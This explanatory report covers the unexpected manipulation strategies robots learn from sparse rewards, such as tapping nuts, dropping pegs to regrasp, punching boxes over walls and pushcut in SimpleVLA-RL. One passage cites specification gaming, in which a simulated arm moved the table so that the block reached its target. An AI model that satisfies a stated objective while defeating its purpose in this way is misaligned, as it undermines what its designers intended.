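# Unexpected manipulation strategies learned by robots under sparse-reward reinforcement learning

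## What is a sparse reward, and why use one to train a robot?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule called the reward turns the result into a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers use it to teach robots manipulation, which means handling objects in tasks such as pushing a block, opening a drawer, or fitting a peg into a hole. For many tasks, the reward depends on little more than whether the robot has finished.

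Robots that learn from such a rule often complete tasks in ways that nobody showed them or planned. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on 20 industrial assembly tasks and gave it no reward for partial progress. Without any reward for dropping things, the arm learned to drop a peg it was holding by the middle and pick it up again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to go into the hole. A much simpler task shows more clearly how this can happen.

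### One arm, one block

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simulated task called FetchPush. A seven-jointed robot arm, modelled on a real product, has to move a block to a target position on a tabletop.

The *state* is the full situation at one instant: the angles and speeds of the joints, and the position, orientation and motion of the block. The program receives 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block, plus the target's coordinates, according to *Push*, the manual page from Farama, which now maintains the task. It then outputs an *action*, which here is four numbers. Three move the gripper left or right, forward or back, and up or down. The fourth would open and close the fingers, but in FetchPush it does nothing because the designers locked the fingers shut.

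The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it. In FetchPush, the policy picks a new action 25 times a second. One attempt, or *episode*, lasts 50 actions by default, or about two seconds. The simulator then puts the gripper back, places the block at a new random spot at least 10 cm from it, and picks a new random target for the next episode.

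After every action the robot receives a reward. What training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used 0.98 for an earlier version of the same arm and task. At that value, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 36% as much as an immediate one. The best policy has the highest average return over all possible starting positions of the block and the target.

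### Two rewards for the same task

FetchPush comes with two rewards, and the user picks one.

The *sparse reward* is 0 at any step where the block lies within 5 cm of its target and −1 at every other step, no matter how close the block is. The return is higher the sooner the block arrives. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.98, an episode has a return of about −16.6 if the block arrives after 20 steps and stays there, −27.7 if it arrives after 40 and stays, and −31.8 if it never arrives.

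The *dense reward* is the negative of the distance between block and target, in metres. The robot earns −0.20 per step when the block is 20 cm away and −0.10 when it is 10 cm away, so every nudge toward the target raises the reward immediately. Adding terms of this kind to make learning easier is called *reward shaping*.

The *success test* is the condition that determines whether the robot has succeeded. In FetchPush, it compares the block's position with the target's. Of the 25 numbers that describe the gripper and block, the test uses only the block's three coordinates. The result does not depend on where the gripper is, which way up the block landed, what path it took or how hard the arm hit it. The robot therefore gets the same reward of 0 whether the block slid or tumbled to the target. Plappert and colleagues report that the learned behaviour is usually a mixture of pushing and rolling.

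The designers locked the fingers to prevent grasping. The reward could not prevent it, since a block that the arm carries to the target passes the test just as well as one that it pushes there. A designer who cares about the method has to enforce it with something other than this reward.

Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Playing*, give the general form. A sparse reward is a constant whenever

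d(s, s_g) ≤ ε

and zero otherwise, where s is the current state, s_g a goal state, d a measure of distance and ε a small tolerance. The detail that matters most is easy to skip over: they define d on a *subset* of the variables that make up the state. Whatever the designer leaves out of that subset, the robot may do with as it likes.

The dense reward in FetchPush is calculated from the same two positions, so it does not specify pushing either, but it does penalise detours. A policy that first moves the block away from the target, perhaps to reach it from a better side, scores lower on every step of the detour. Plappert and colleagues make this point about a simulated hand that has to turn an object. It may be better to get a proper hold on the object before turning it, but a dense reward favours heading straight for the goal, so it "biases the policy towards a specific strategy".

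Many researchers instead use 1 for success and 0 for failure, often given once for the whole episode. This can matter because, as *PolicyTrim* (2026) points out, a plain success-or-failure reward does not distinguish a short completion from a long one, whereas FetchPush penalizes each step of delay. Tolerances also vary. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted a push as successful within 7 cm of the target, while Zhang and colleagues require a part to be within 1 mm of its assembled position. Zhang and colleagues also subtract a small penalty for large actions, fast joint movements and high torque. Their reward still counts as sparse in the sense that matters, because the penalty measures effort rather than progress and the robot gets no credit for being nearly done.

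### Why engineers choose the sparse version

The main reason to train a robot with a sparse reward is that it is easy to write. Riedmiller and colleagues give the example of a robot that must open a box and put a block inside. A force sensor in the bottom of the box is enough to define the reward, however long and awkward the movements needed to get the block there. For assembly, the reward can sometimes come from existing design files. *Play2Perfect* (2026) derives its sparse rewards from the product's computer-aided design, which specifies where each part ends up. Zhang and colleagues use the same reward rule for nuts, gears, pegs and electrical connectors, although threading a nut and plugging in a connector require different movements.

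A dense reward takes more work to design. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project on stacking one toy brick on another, which needed a cost function with five fairly complicated terms, carefully weighted against each other. Designing such a function well takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task. The designer must also know what good behaviour looks like, and sometimes nobody does. OpenAI released FetchPush and seven other tasks in 2018 with both sparse and dense rewards, but encouraged researchers to use the sparse versions because it considered them more realistic for robotics.

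A sparse reward also lets the robot find its own method. Riedmiller and colleagues argue that a reward shaped by the experimenter will inevitably bias the solutions a robot can find, while a sparse one leaves room for solutions that are new and possibly better. The title of *What, not how* (Vezzani, Neunert and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea, that the engineer specifies the task but not how to do it. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), for example, any attempt that opens the drawer earns a reward of 1.

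Hertweck, Riedmiller and colleagues (2020) write in *Simple Sensor Intentions for Exploration* that sparse rewards strongly *mitigate* the bias on the final solution, which is more accurate than saying they eliminate it. A sparse reward removes the bias that comes from the designer's idea of the intermediate steps, but other parts of the task still favour some solutions over others. In FetchPush, the per-step penalty favours fast methods, the two-second limit rules out slow ones, and the locked fingers rule out grasping.

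### What it costs

At the start of training, the policy is close to random. The gripper moves about, and the block either stays where it is or slides somewhere away from its target. Every step earns −1 and every episode has the same return, −31.8, so the training algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. A policy that never succeeds learns nothing, however many attempts it makes, because, as OpenAI explains, a constant reward contains no learning signal.

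The same thing happens with much larger networks. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Engineers usually train one to imitate human-operated demonstrations, and some then continue with reinforcement learning. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, do this with a reward of 1 for a successful episode and 0 for a failed one. Their algorithm runs a group of attempts from the same starting point and scores each attempt i by comparing its reward with the others:

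Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

A positive score makes the actions in that attempt more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. If every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the network doesn't change. Li and colleagues therefore discard these groups and keep sampling until they have a batch of groups that each contain both successes and failures.

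Learning therefore depends on a first success reached by chance, which is very unlikely for most tasks. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem without a robot, in which an algorithm must change a row of n switches from one random setting to another. Each action flips one switch, and the reward is −1 until the row matches the target. With 40 switches there are about a trillion possible settings. A standard algorithm without further help could solve the problem only up to 13 switches. When they tried a closely related algorithm on the simulated arm, it failed at all three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up a box and moving it to a point in the air.

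This problem persists despite better algorithms. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) tested PPO, one of the most widely used training algorithms, on tasks with deliberately simple sparse rewards and found that it often failed to learn anything meaningful within a practical number of attempts. In *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026), PPO and another standard algorithm scored zero on a task called Unlock, while the paper's own method reached 88%. Researchers can help a robot reach its first success, for example by replaying failures as if their outcomes had been intended or by starting some episodes with the task half done, but each such method adds something to the bare reward.

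On a physical robot, learning from a sparse reward can also take days. Vezzani and colleagues trained a real arm to insert a star-shaped peg into a matching hole. Even with extra rewards to encourage useful skills such as reaching and grasping, the arm first inserted the peg after about 5,000 episodes, or nearly five days of running.

That is the main reason so much of this training happens in *simulation*, where a physics program computes how the robot and the objects move. Plappert and colleagues trained each FetchPush policy for 4.75 million steps on a single computer. At 25 steps a second, a real arm would need about 53 hours of uninterrupted motion to do the same, plus the time someone spends putting the block back. Zhang and colleagues ran up to roughly 256,000 copies of their simulated workbench at once. Simulators only approximate contact between objects, though, and manipulation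 consists mostly of contact. Running a simulation-trained policy on a physical robot is called *sim-to-real transfer*, and it can fail. Zhang and colleagues have so far reported results only in simulation.

### What counts as unexpected

Researchers use words such as "emergent", "novel" and "surprising" loosely. In this report, a strategy is *unexpected* if it is absent from any demonstrations the robot learned from, the reward does not specify it, and the designers did not foresee it.

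Anyone with the training data can check whether a strategy appeared in the demonstrations. A policy trained from scratch has no demonstrations, so any strategy it learns counts as new. Requiring a strategy to be new is more restrictive for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which have already learned from demonstrations. Li and colleagues coined "pushcut" for behaviour that appeared during reinforcement learning and went beyond anything in the model's earlier training. For example, a model that had learned to grasp a can began to push it.

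The reward can also be inspected, though it is useful to check which part of the behaviour it leaves out. Vezzani and colleagues rewarded reaching, grasping and lifting as separate auxiliary skills. No reward covered turning the peg so that its star-shaped tip matched the hole, so the robot had to find its own method for that part.

Whether a strategy was foreseen is harder to establish, because it depends on what the designers had in mind. Vezzani and colleagues state that they had not considered the robot's ways of turning the peg when they designed the task. But they did foresee the problem and roughly how it might be solved. They had deliberately built the controls so that the arm could not turn the peg while holding it, and they expected that a solution might take several grasps.

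Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, apply to robots a test for emergence that they had devised earlier with Mathieu Capcarrère. The test requires surprise from an observer who knows the design completely, watches the system run, and finds the link between the design and the behaviour non-obvious. Because people are easy to surprise, Ronald and Sipper judge the surprise by how long it survives an effort to explain the behaviour. By that standard the rolling block in FetchPush barely qualifies, since anyone who has pushed a box with one finger has seen it tip over. A roboticist who had pictured a smooth push might have been surprised for a minute or so.

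The judgement therefore depends on the observer. The evidence for it is usually what the designers report afterwards in a paper, and a surprising result makes that paper more interesting. Their account is still evidence, but it is weaker than a dataset or a line of code.

An unexpected strategy can still be a good one. The arm that drops its peg and takes a better grip is doing what its designers wanted in a sensible way. In *specification gaming*, by contrast, a system satisfies the stated objective but defeats its purpose. For example, a simulated arm that was supposed to slide a block across a table moved the table instead. A success test that only compares the block's position with the target position would reward both a clever push and a moved table.

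## Which unplanned strategies do robots learn from scratch?

The arm that drops its peg learned several other strategies from the same reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate ten of them, eight for fitting a single part and two that appear when the robot has several parts to fit. Nobody demonstrated any of them to the arm. Each gets around a physical difficulty, and in each the arm relies on more than a firm grip, using brief contact, gravity, a nearby surface, or the freedom to do its jobs in any order. Earlier robots, some of them physical, learned the same kinds of strategies.

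### One arm, twenty assembly tasks

The tasks come from a board that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses as a benchmark for assembly robots. The robot has to thread nuts onto bolts, push gears onto posts, slide pegs and rods into holes, and plug electrical connectors into sockets. The smallest parts are 4 mm across, some fits leave no clearance, and a nut that tilts slightly can jam.

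Zhang and colleagues simulate a Franka Panda, a research arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. The policy receives readings from the arm and point clouds of the surfaces of the part, its destination and the robot. It gets no label for the task, so it has to tell a nut from a gear by shape. It has 15 seconds, or 375 actions, to bring the part within 1 mm of its assembled position. If it succeeds, it receives a single reward of 1, minus the small penalty for effort, and the episode ends.

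Episodes start from many different configurations, called *reset states*. The part may lie on the table, even upside down, or it may already be in the gripper or partly assembled. Training uses a rule from *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) to favour reset states from which the policy succeeds about half the time.

A single policy trained on all 20 tasks reached 98.2% success in training. That average covers every kind of start, including easy ones with the part nearly in place, so it doesn't measure success on only the parts lying loose on the table. The largest training run scored 97.4% on a fixed set of starts. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each task with the same reward. These policies averaged 81.4%, and on three tasks with small parts they succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, mainly because they could not reliably pick the parts up.

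All of this happened in simulation. An episode ends if any joint exceeds the real arm's speed or torque limit, which rules out strategies that the arm would be too slow or too weak to perform. But Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the policy with real sensor data, delays, or contact that behaves differently from the simulator's. Differences in contact matter for the strategies below because a tap or a drop depends more on friction and bounce than a firm grasp does.

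### Touching without gripping

A simulated arm threads an M4 nut onto a 4 mm thick bolt by repeatedly tapping one side of the nut with a fingertip, rather than using the more obvious method of pinching and twisting it. Each off-centre tap turns the nut a little, and the thread moves it slightly along the bolt.

For the larger M16 nut, the same policy moves the gripper around the nut while turning it by fingertip contact. A likely advantage of both methods is that pushing with a fingertip avoids the need to regrip. A gripper that clamps a nut and twists soon reaches the end of its wrist's travel, and then has to let go, turn back and clamp again.

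The arm also uses a fingertip to shovel an 8 mm rod across the surface to a spot where it is easier to lift. Roboticists call this *non-prehensile manipulation*, which means moving an object without grasping it. In a related strategy, the arm grips a gear from the side, lets it pivot between the fingertips until it lies level above its post, and then fits it.

Physical robots had already learned to nudge objects before picking them up by 2018. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) used seven real arms to collect more than 580,000 grasp attempts. An arm received a reward of 1 if it was holding an object above a certain height at the end of an attempt, and a penalty of 0.05 for each step. The arms used camera images throughout each attempt, while most grasping systems of the time chose a grasp point from an image and then reached for it without checking again. The arms learned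 to push objects into better positions, probe them for a good hold, and let go and try again. They succeeded in 96% of grasps on objects that were not used in training.

A robot can't grasp some objects until they have been moved. For example, a phone lying flat on a table leaves too little room for the fingers. In *Uni-PNP*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,218 simulated objects in positions where a grasp-planning program could find no collision-free grasp. Their policy learned to tip an object up with the gripper and close on it in one movement. It brought the objects to their target positions and orientations in 76% of attempts.

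The oddest use of contact is a punch that a simulated arm learned in *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani, 2019). The researchers adapted FetchSlide, a related task to FetchPush that uses the same arm. They let the arm use its fingers and built a wall 3 cm high across a larger table. The target lay beyond the wall and out of the arm's reach. The wall would block a sliding box, so they expected the robot to learn to throw.

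The robot first learned to punch the box. The gripper pressed it hard against the table, and because the simulated box was slightly elastic, it bounced over the wall. The policy's inputs did not include the box's elasticity, weight or friction, so it could only have learned about the bounce by hitting the box. The robot learned to throw the box later, probably because throwing needs better control of the fingers, and then used both strategies. Whether a real 2 kg box would bounce this way depends on its material, and Vargas and colleagues name the quality of the simulation as a limitation.

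### Letting go

Letting go is one of the few ways a two-fingered gripper can change its hold on an object. A robot that drops something may therefore be adjusting its grip, even though dropping things normally looks like a malfunction.

The simulated assembly arm regrasps its 8 mm peg for this reason. Some training episodes begin with the peg already between the fingers, so the arm may not have chosen the awkward first grip. Zhang and colleagues write in their paper that the arm "drops" the peg, while the caption on their project page describes the gripper putting it down. The pictures show the same manoeuvre, but only the paper's wording makes it sound like an accident that the arm learned to use.

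The arm does much the same with a D-sub connector, the wide, lopsided plug found on older computer equipment, which fits its socket only one way round. The arm sets the plug down and picks it up again at an angle that lines up with the socket. Gravity also helps with an M12 nut standing on its edge. The gripper rolls the nut onto a flat face, ready to go onto the bolt.

Six years earlier, Vezzani and colleagues had seen a real arm make bolder use of gravity. The handle of their star-tipped peg was a rectangular block, so when the peg fell into the basket in front of the robot, it settled with the star in one of two orientations, only one of which fit the hole. To change from the wrong orientation to the right one, the peg had to roll about its long axis. The gripper could reach down only from above and turn only about the vertical axis, so no wrist movement could roll a peg it was holding.

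The arm developed two ways to turn the peg the right way up. One was to pick up the peg, carry it over the sloping side of the basket and drop it, repeating this until it happened to land correctly. The arm sometimes dropped the peg in the middle, but more often over the slopes, where it was more likely to flip. The other was to leave the peg lying in the basket and poke a corner of the star until it rolled over.

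Vezzani and colleagues found the poking very impressive, but it faded as training went on. Poking generally took longer than dropping the object a few times, and its force could exceed the robot's safety limit of 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 litres of water, which ended the episode without reward.

After about 21 days of training, the arm inserted the peg in 85% of attempts when the star started the right way round and in 73% when it did not. Most failures came from running out of time, because the result of each drop depended partly on luck. A second policy, which started untrained but had the data recorded in the first run, reached 90% for both starting orientations. These figures come from one physical robot and one run of each kind, so they are weak evidence of how often repeated training would produce the dropping strategy.

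At each step, the policy received only its last few observations and actions, so it could not count its drops or follow a stored plan to keep trying. It picked up the peg and dropped it if the star lay the wrong way round, and tried to put it in the hole if the star lay the right way round. It kept trying because it applied the same rule after every drop.

### Using walls and tables

In another group of strategies, the robot presses an object against something fixed. The simulated assembly arm holds a waterproof connector against the board to turn it before plugging it in. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), an arm pushes a table leg against the tabletop to improve its grip before screwing the leg in. Zhu and colleagues' policy also uses the table to turn objects that the robot is holding. Roboticists call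 this *extrinsic dexterity*, meaning that the robot uses its surroundings to help move an object in ways that a hand with more fingers could manage alone.

Zhou and Held (2022), in *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, studied one such problem. A flat cardboard box, 15 by 20 by 5 cm, lies in a bin and is too wide for the gripper to grasp from above. The gripper could hold it from the side, with one finger above the box and one below, but the bottom of the bin blocks the lower finger.

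The policy solved this by using a wall of the bin. The gripper pushed the side of the box with its upper finger, so that the box jammed against the wall and began to rotate upwards. The gripper turned with it until the lower finger was underneath. Then it let the box fall onto that finger, adjusted its position, and was ready to close.

Zhou and Held's trained network used two methods to grasp the box, depending on how it was lying. In one, the gripper started with its upper finger. In the other, it tipped the box until it stood on its side and grasped it from there. Scooping the box up with the lower finger seems more natural, since that finger has to end up underneath anyway, but policies that did this during training usually got stuck because the gripper could not then work the box in between its fingers.

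When Zhou and Held removed the walls and trained again, the policies pushed the box off the table and had a 0% success rate.

They then ran the policy on a physical arm, making ten attempts at each of ten test cases, and it grasped and lifted the object in 78% of attempts. They had varied the size, weight and friction of the simulated box during training, and a policy trained without that variation succeeded in 33%. The simulated objects were all boxes, but the robot also lifted a bottle in eight attempts out of ten and a plastic container in all ten. It did worst with a box holding eight loose erasers, which it lifted in four attempts out of ten.

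### Changing the order of work

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on up to ten parts at once, with a separate policy for each number of parts. The robot receives a reward only when every part is in place, and nobody specifies the order in which to place them.

In one pictured episode, a USB connector lies in a far corner of the workspace. The arm brings it closer and puts it down, fits an 8 mm rod, and then returns to plug the connector in. In another, the arm has to thread an M12 nut right beside a network connector, and it makes small turns so that the gripper does not touch the connector. The policies also move aside parts that are in the way.

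Zhang and colleagues call this "planning-like", a suitably careful term because the system contains no separate planner and nothing in the pictures shows that the network had computed the whole sequence when the arm went to fetch the connector. The training framework gives a policy the current scene, the state of the arm and the last action. A connector within reach may be enough to indicate that the task is unfinished, much as the orientation of the star was enough for the arm with the basket. Even so, fetching the connector early brought no immediate reward and was useful only because of what the arm did later.

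The success rate falls from 99% with one part to 92% with five and 84% with ten. Much of this drop is expected, because a robot that fits each part with 99% reliability will complete all ten only about 90% of the time if the failures are independent. An 84% success rate with ten parts corresponds to a little over 98% reliability on each. The rest of the drop may occur because the board is more crowded, and a part already in place can block the gripper. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained a policy to fill all 20 places in one go.

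### What the designers did supply

Researchers often describe these strategies as emergent because the reward has no term for them. None of the rewards in the studies here had such a term, but that does not mean they were all sparse. A reward can have no term for walls and still increase with each centimetre of progress.

| Study | Strategy with no reward of its own | Reward for partial progress |
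|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Regrasping, tapping, postponing a job | None |
| Vargas and colleagues | Punching the box over the wall | None |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | Nudging and probing before a grasp | None |
| Vezzani and colleagues | Dropping or poking the peg to roll it | None for the insertion itself, but graded rewards for practice skills |
| Zhou and Held | Rotating the box against a wall | Yes, at every step |
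| Zhu and colleagues | Tipping an object into the grasp | Yes, for touching the object and moving it towards its goal |
| Yin and colleagues | Pressing the table leg against the table | Yes, for closing the distance to the object and to the goal |

The 2020 insertion study combined sparse and shaped rewards. The main reward depended only on whether the peg's tip was within 5 mm of the hole's position and its long axis roughly lined up with the hole. The six practice skills had their own rewards, most of which increased as the robot came closer to succeeding. The robot got no reward for turning the star, so only the shape of the hole enforced its orientation, because a wrongly turned star would not go in.

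Zhou and Held's reward came much closer to describing the solution. At every step it measured how far the gripper was from the desired grasp, in position and in angle. It also included a penalty that grew the further six points on an imaginary gripper, placed in the desired grasp, lay below the tabletop. Because the desired grasp moves with the box, the robot could reduce the penalty by tilting the box up. The reward therefore favoured tilting but didn't specify how to do it. When Zhou and Held tried a sparse reward of −1 or 0 instead, the policy learned much more slowly.

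The researchers also put the object in a bin so that the robot would have walls to push against, and gave the arm enough room to reach them. The robot worked out for itself which finger to use, when to let the box fall and how to recover from a slip, but the researchers had already thought of using a wall.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to the assembly results. Zhang and colleagues write that "none of these skills and behaviors were specified", and this is true of their reward. But they also say the board is hard because a robot may have to reorient a part several times before grasping it, or turn it by pressing it against something. They therefore expected manoeuvres of this sort, though perhaps not these particular ones. Of the single-part strategies, tapping the nut seems the most likely to have surprised them, although they do not say which ones did.

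The punch is the strongest example of an unexpected strategy because the robot learned it without demonstrations, the reward was sparse, and Vargas and colleagues say they had expected a different method.

### How often the robots use them

Zhang and colleagues present each strategy as one short series of stills, which shows that it occurred at least once, but they do not report how often any of the strategies occurs. The video on their project page shows four ten-part runs, selected from the successful runs of a policy that fails about one run in six.

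The high success rates imply that the policy has dependable ways of coping with bad grips and awkward starting positions, but the published results don't show how often it uses tapping. It could tap to thread almost every M4 nut, or only in one episode out of a hundred, when the nut has stuck.

The older studies leave similar gaps. Kalashnikov and colleagues illustrate their robots' behaviour with selected examples. Vezzani and colleagues report that poking gave way to dropping, but not how common either was at any stage. Zhou and Held sort the physical robot's failures into seven types, the most common of which was repeatedly lifting and lowering the box without making progress. They do not say how many successes came from dropping the box onto the lower finger and how many from standing it on its side.

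Vargas and colleagues ran about 500,000 test episodes for each version of their task. For the table with the wall, they plotted the shares of successful episodes that used punches and grabs at each target distance. Throwing often earned more reward, especially for targets just past the wall, because a box punched towards a near target tended to hit the wall. The robot was more likely to punch when the target was further away. At distances where both methods worked about equally well, it showed no clear preference.

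These figures come from a simulation modified to record each time the robot gripped the box and each time it moved the box without gripping it. A similar log for the M4 nut would show whether the policy normally threads it by tapping.

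## What happens when a robot that was shown one method is rewarded only for success?

The robots in the last section learned from scratch, whereas vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually start from demonstrations. Even when every demonstration uses the same method, practice can lead a robot to replace that method as well as improve at it. The "pushcut" behaviour that Li and colleagues reported in SimpleVLA-RL is an example of such a replacement.

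### The can and the pot

Li and colleagues released the study in September 2025 and published a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action (VLA) model built on a language model with seven billion parameters. Their version receives one camera image, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It builds movements from 256 action tokens and gives each token a probability, much as a language model does with words. Sampling from those probabilities makes each attempt different, so the model can explore.

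The main tasks come from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots that varies the clutter, lighting, background and table height. Li and colleagues chose 12 of its 50 tasks and trained a separate model on each. Each model first learned to imitate 1,000 demonstrations of its task, then trained with the success-or-failure reward in 1,000 simulated scenes, with eight attempts per group. The tests used 100 other scenes.

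In the task "move can pot", the robot has to put a can next to a pot. Every demonstration grasps the can, moves it and puts it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can straight to its destination. It also learned to push in "place A to the left/right of B", where the demonstrations again grasp object A and set it down beside object B. The name "pushcut" is short for a push-driven shortcut. Li and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the reward, which is 1 whether the can arrives by carrying or by pushing. (Whether a push really counts as "placing" something is a separate question.)

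### Loosening the hold of the demonstrations

After imitating a thousand grasps, a model assigns nearly all its probability to grasping. Li and colleagues observe that VLAs tend to settle on a narrow set of solutions because their demonstrations are similar. They made four choices that increase the probability of rare actions.

Li and colleagues discarded groups in which every attempt had the same result. They also raised the *sampling temperature* from 1.0 to 1.6 during practice. This temperature is a number T that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, so a higher T makes the probabilities more even. If the model had just two options, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, this change would increase the unlikely option's share to about 5.4%. In tests, the model always takes its most probable action.

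They also changed a limit on how far one update can move the model. The training algorithm compares an action's new probability with its probability when the robot made the attempt:

r = π_new(action | state) / π_old(action | state)

Normally the algorithm stops encouraging an action once r reaches 1.2. Li and colleagues raised this upper limit to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. The change matters only for less likely actions, because an action that already has a 90% probability can't become 1.2 times as likely. If an action with a 1% probability rose to the limit in each of ten successive updates, it would reach about 6% under the old limit and about 12% under the new one.

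The last choice was to leave out a common safeguard. Many training methods keep a frozen copy of the original model and maximise

expected reward − β · D_KL(new policy ‖ original policy)

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ, and β sets the price of drifting apart. Li and colleagues dropped the penalty, partly because it could discourage new behaviour. With no penalty, a model that abandons grasping altogether loses nothing by it.

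They tested these choices on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks from another simulated benchmark. Mixed groups and the higher temperature each improved success by about 15 percentage points, and the higher limit improved it by about 10. Removing the penalty improved success only slightly but cut training time by about 10%. They did not count pushes in these comparisons, so the results do not show which choice, if any, pushcut depended on.

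The gains in success aren't consistent across models either. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried similar changes on a VLA called π0.5. In conditions like those in training, ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 85.9% success, compared with 85.2% with more random noise, 85.3% with a higher upper limit, and 87.1% with an *added* penalty for drift. In changed conditions, the higher limit did best of the three changes, averaging 72.6% against 71.1% for ordinary training.

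Some designers want the model to stay close to what it learned by imitation. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes training a vision-language-action (VLA) model inside a learned simulation of the world, using reinforcement learning to refine actions "rather than discover them". Staying close to the original policy also limits how much the model can exploit the simulator's errors.

### What practice added

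Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate across the 12 two-armed tasks from 38.3% to 68.8%. π0, another vision-language-action model, was trained only on demonstrations and averaged 52.7%. On the can task, the success rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2%.

Pushing can't account for most of the improvement. The largest gains came in hitting a block with a hammer (28.1% to 87.5%) and lifting a pot (10.1% to 64.1%), and a robot can't lift a pot by pushing it. In "place A to the left of B", where the model did learn to push, the success rate rose only from 37.5% to 45.3%, the smallest gain of the twelve tasks.

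The method can work with very few demonstrations. On the LIBERO benchmark, the model averaged 48.9% success across four sets of ten tasks after imitating one demonstration of each task. Reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%, above the 91.0% it reached by imitating 500 demonstrations per set. On LIBERO-Long, one of the four sets, success rose from 17.3% to 91.7%.

Li and colleagues also tested how each kind of training affected tasks it left out. They took models that had imitated one demonstration per task, trained them further on nine tasks of a set by either imitation or reinforcement learning, and tested them on the tenth. Further imitation often fitted the models so closely to the nine tasks that they could no longer do the tenth. On three held-out tasks from the LIBERO-Goal set, success fell to 0% almost immediately with further imitation, while reinforcement learning improved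 it by 5 to 15 percentage points. On one task that involved picking up a bowl from between a plate and a ramekin, reinforcement learning raised success from 43.3% to 71.8%, and further imitation lowered it by about 10 points.

### How much imitation the push needed

In pushcut, the robot ended up skipping the central step of the demonstrations, which might suggest that they were unnecessary. Li and colleagues checked this on five RoboTwin tasks, including all three in which they report pushing. They gave the model 0, 100 or 1,000 demonstrations and then applied the same reinforcement learning.

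Without demonstrations, every model scored 0% both before and after practice. Despite extensive general pretraining, the models showed no behaviour relevant to the tasks, so no attempt earned a reward.

| Task | 100 demonstrations, before and after practice | 1,000 demonstrations, before and after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Move can to pot | 9.4% → 51.6% | 28.1% → 61.2% |
| Place A left of B | 7.8% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 45.3% |
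| Place A right of B | 7.8% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 37.5% |
| Place phone on stand | 10.1% → 18.8% | 17.1% → 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% → 4.3% | 29.7% → 68.3% |
| Average | 7.3% → 25.4% | 28.2% → 50.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning has a threshold, with negligible gains when a model's starting success rate is below about 5%. Zero is certainly a threshold, but the 5% figure rests on one case, the two-bottle task, which started at 1.2%. In the other results, the gains don't track starting success very well. With 100 demonstrations, the phone task started highest and gained only 8.7 points, while the can task started slightly lower and gained 42.2.

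A rough calculation suggests a slope rather than a cliff. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The can model starts at a 28.1% success rate with 1,000 demonstrations, and at that rate about 93% of groups would be usable. The share would fall to about 55% at a starting rate of 9.4%, about 9% at 1.2%, and none at zero. These estimates treat all scenes as equally hard and ignore the higher temperature during practice. A model that starts at 1.2% can learn, but training has to discard most of its attempts.

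The new strategy therefore depended on the old one. Imitation taught the model to recognise the can, bring the gripper to it and move towards the pot, all of which a push also requires. The first successful pushes may have been failed grasps, in which the gripper didn't close on the can but still pushed it to the right place. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues don't describe how the first pushes happened. They also don't say whether the model with 100 demonstrations learned to push.

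### Was the push new?

The best-supported part of the claim is that the demonstrations for the can task contain no pushes. Li and colleagues go further and describe the behaviour as beyond anything in the model's previous training. That training includes the large datasets VLAs learn from before they see a particular task, and Li and colleagues do not report searching those datasets for pushing. However, the model scored 0% without demonstrations, which suggests that pretraining alone had not given it a usable push for this robot.

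It is harder to tell whether the model that had imitated the demonstrations already produced the push on rare occasions. *Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a search for behaviours that policies trained by imitation produce only rarely. In a block-pushing task, the search found pushes from unusual sides of the block. In a task that involved fitting an object onto a square peg, it found attempts in which the robot failed, backed off and tried again.

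Li and colleagues compare pushcut with the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning with simple rule-based rewards. During training, the model began to stop partway through a solution and reconsider its approach. The comparison is fair with respect to training, because both systems were rewarded for the outcome and the reward didn't specify how to achieve it. But it doesn't help show that the push was new, because researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

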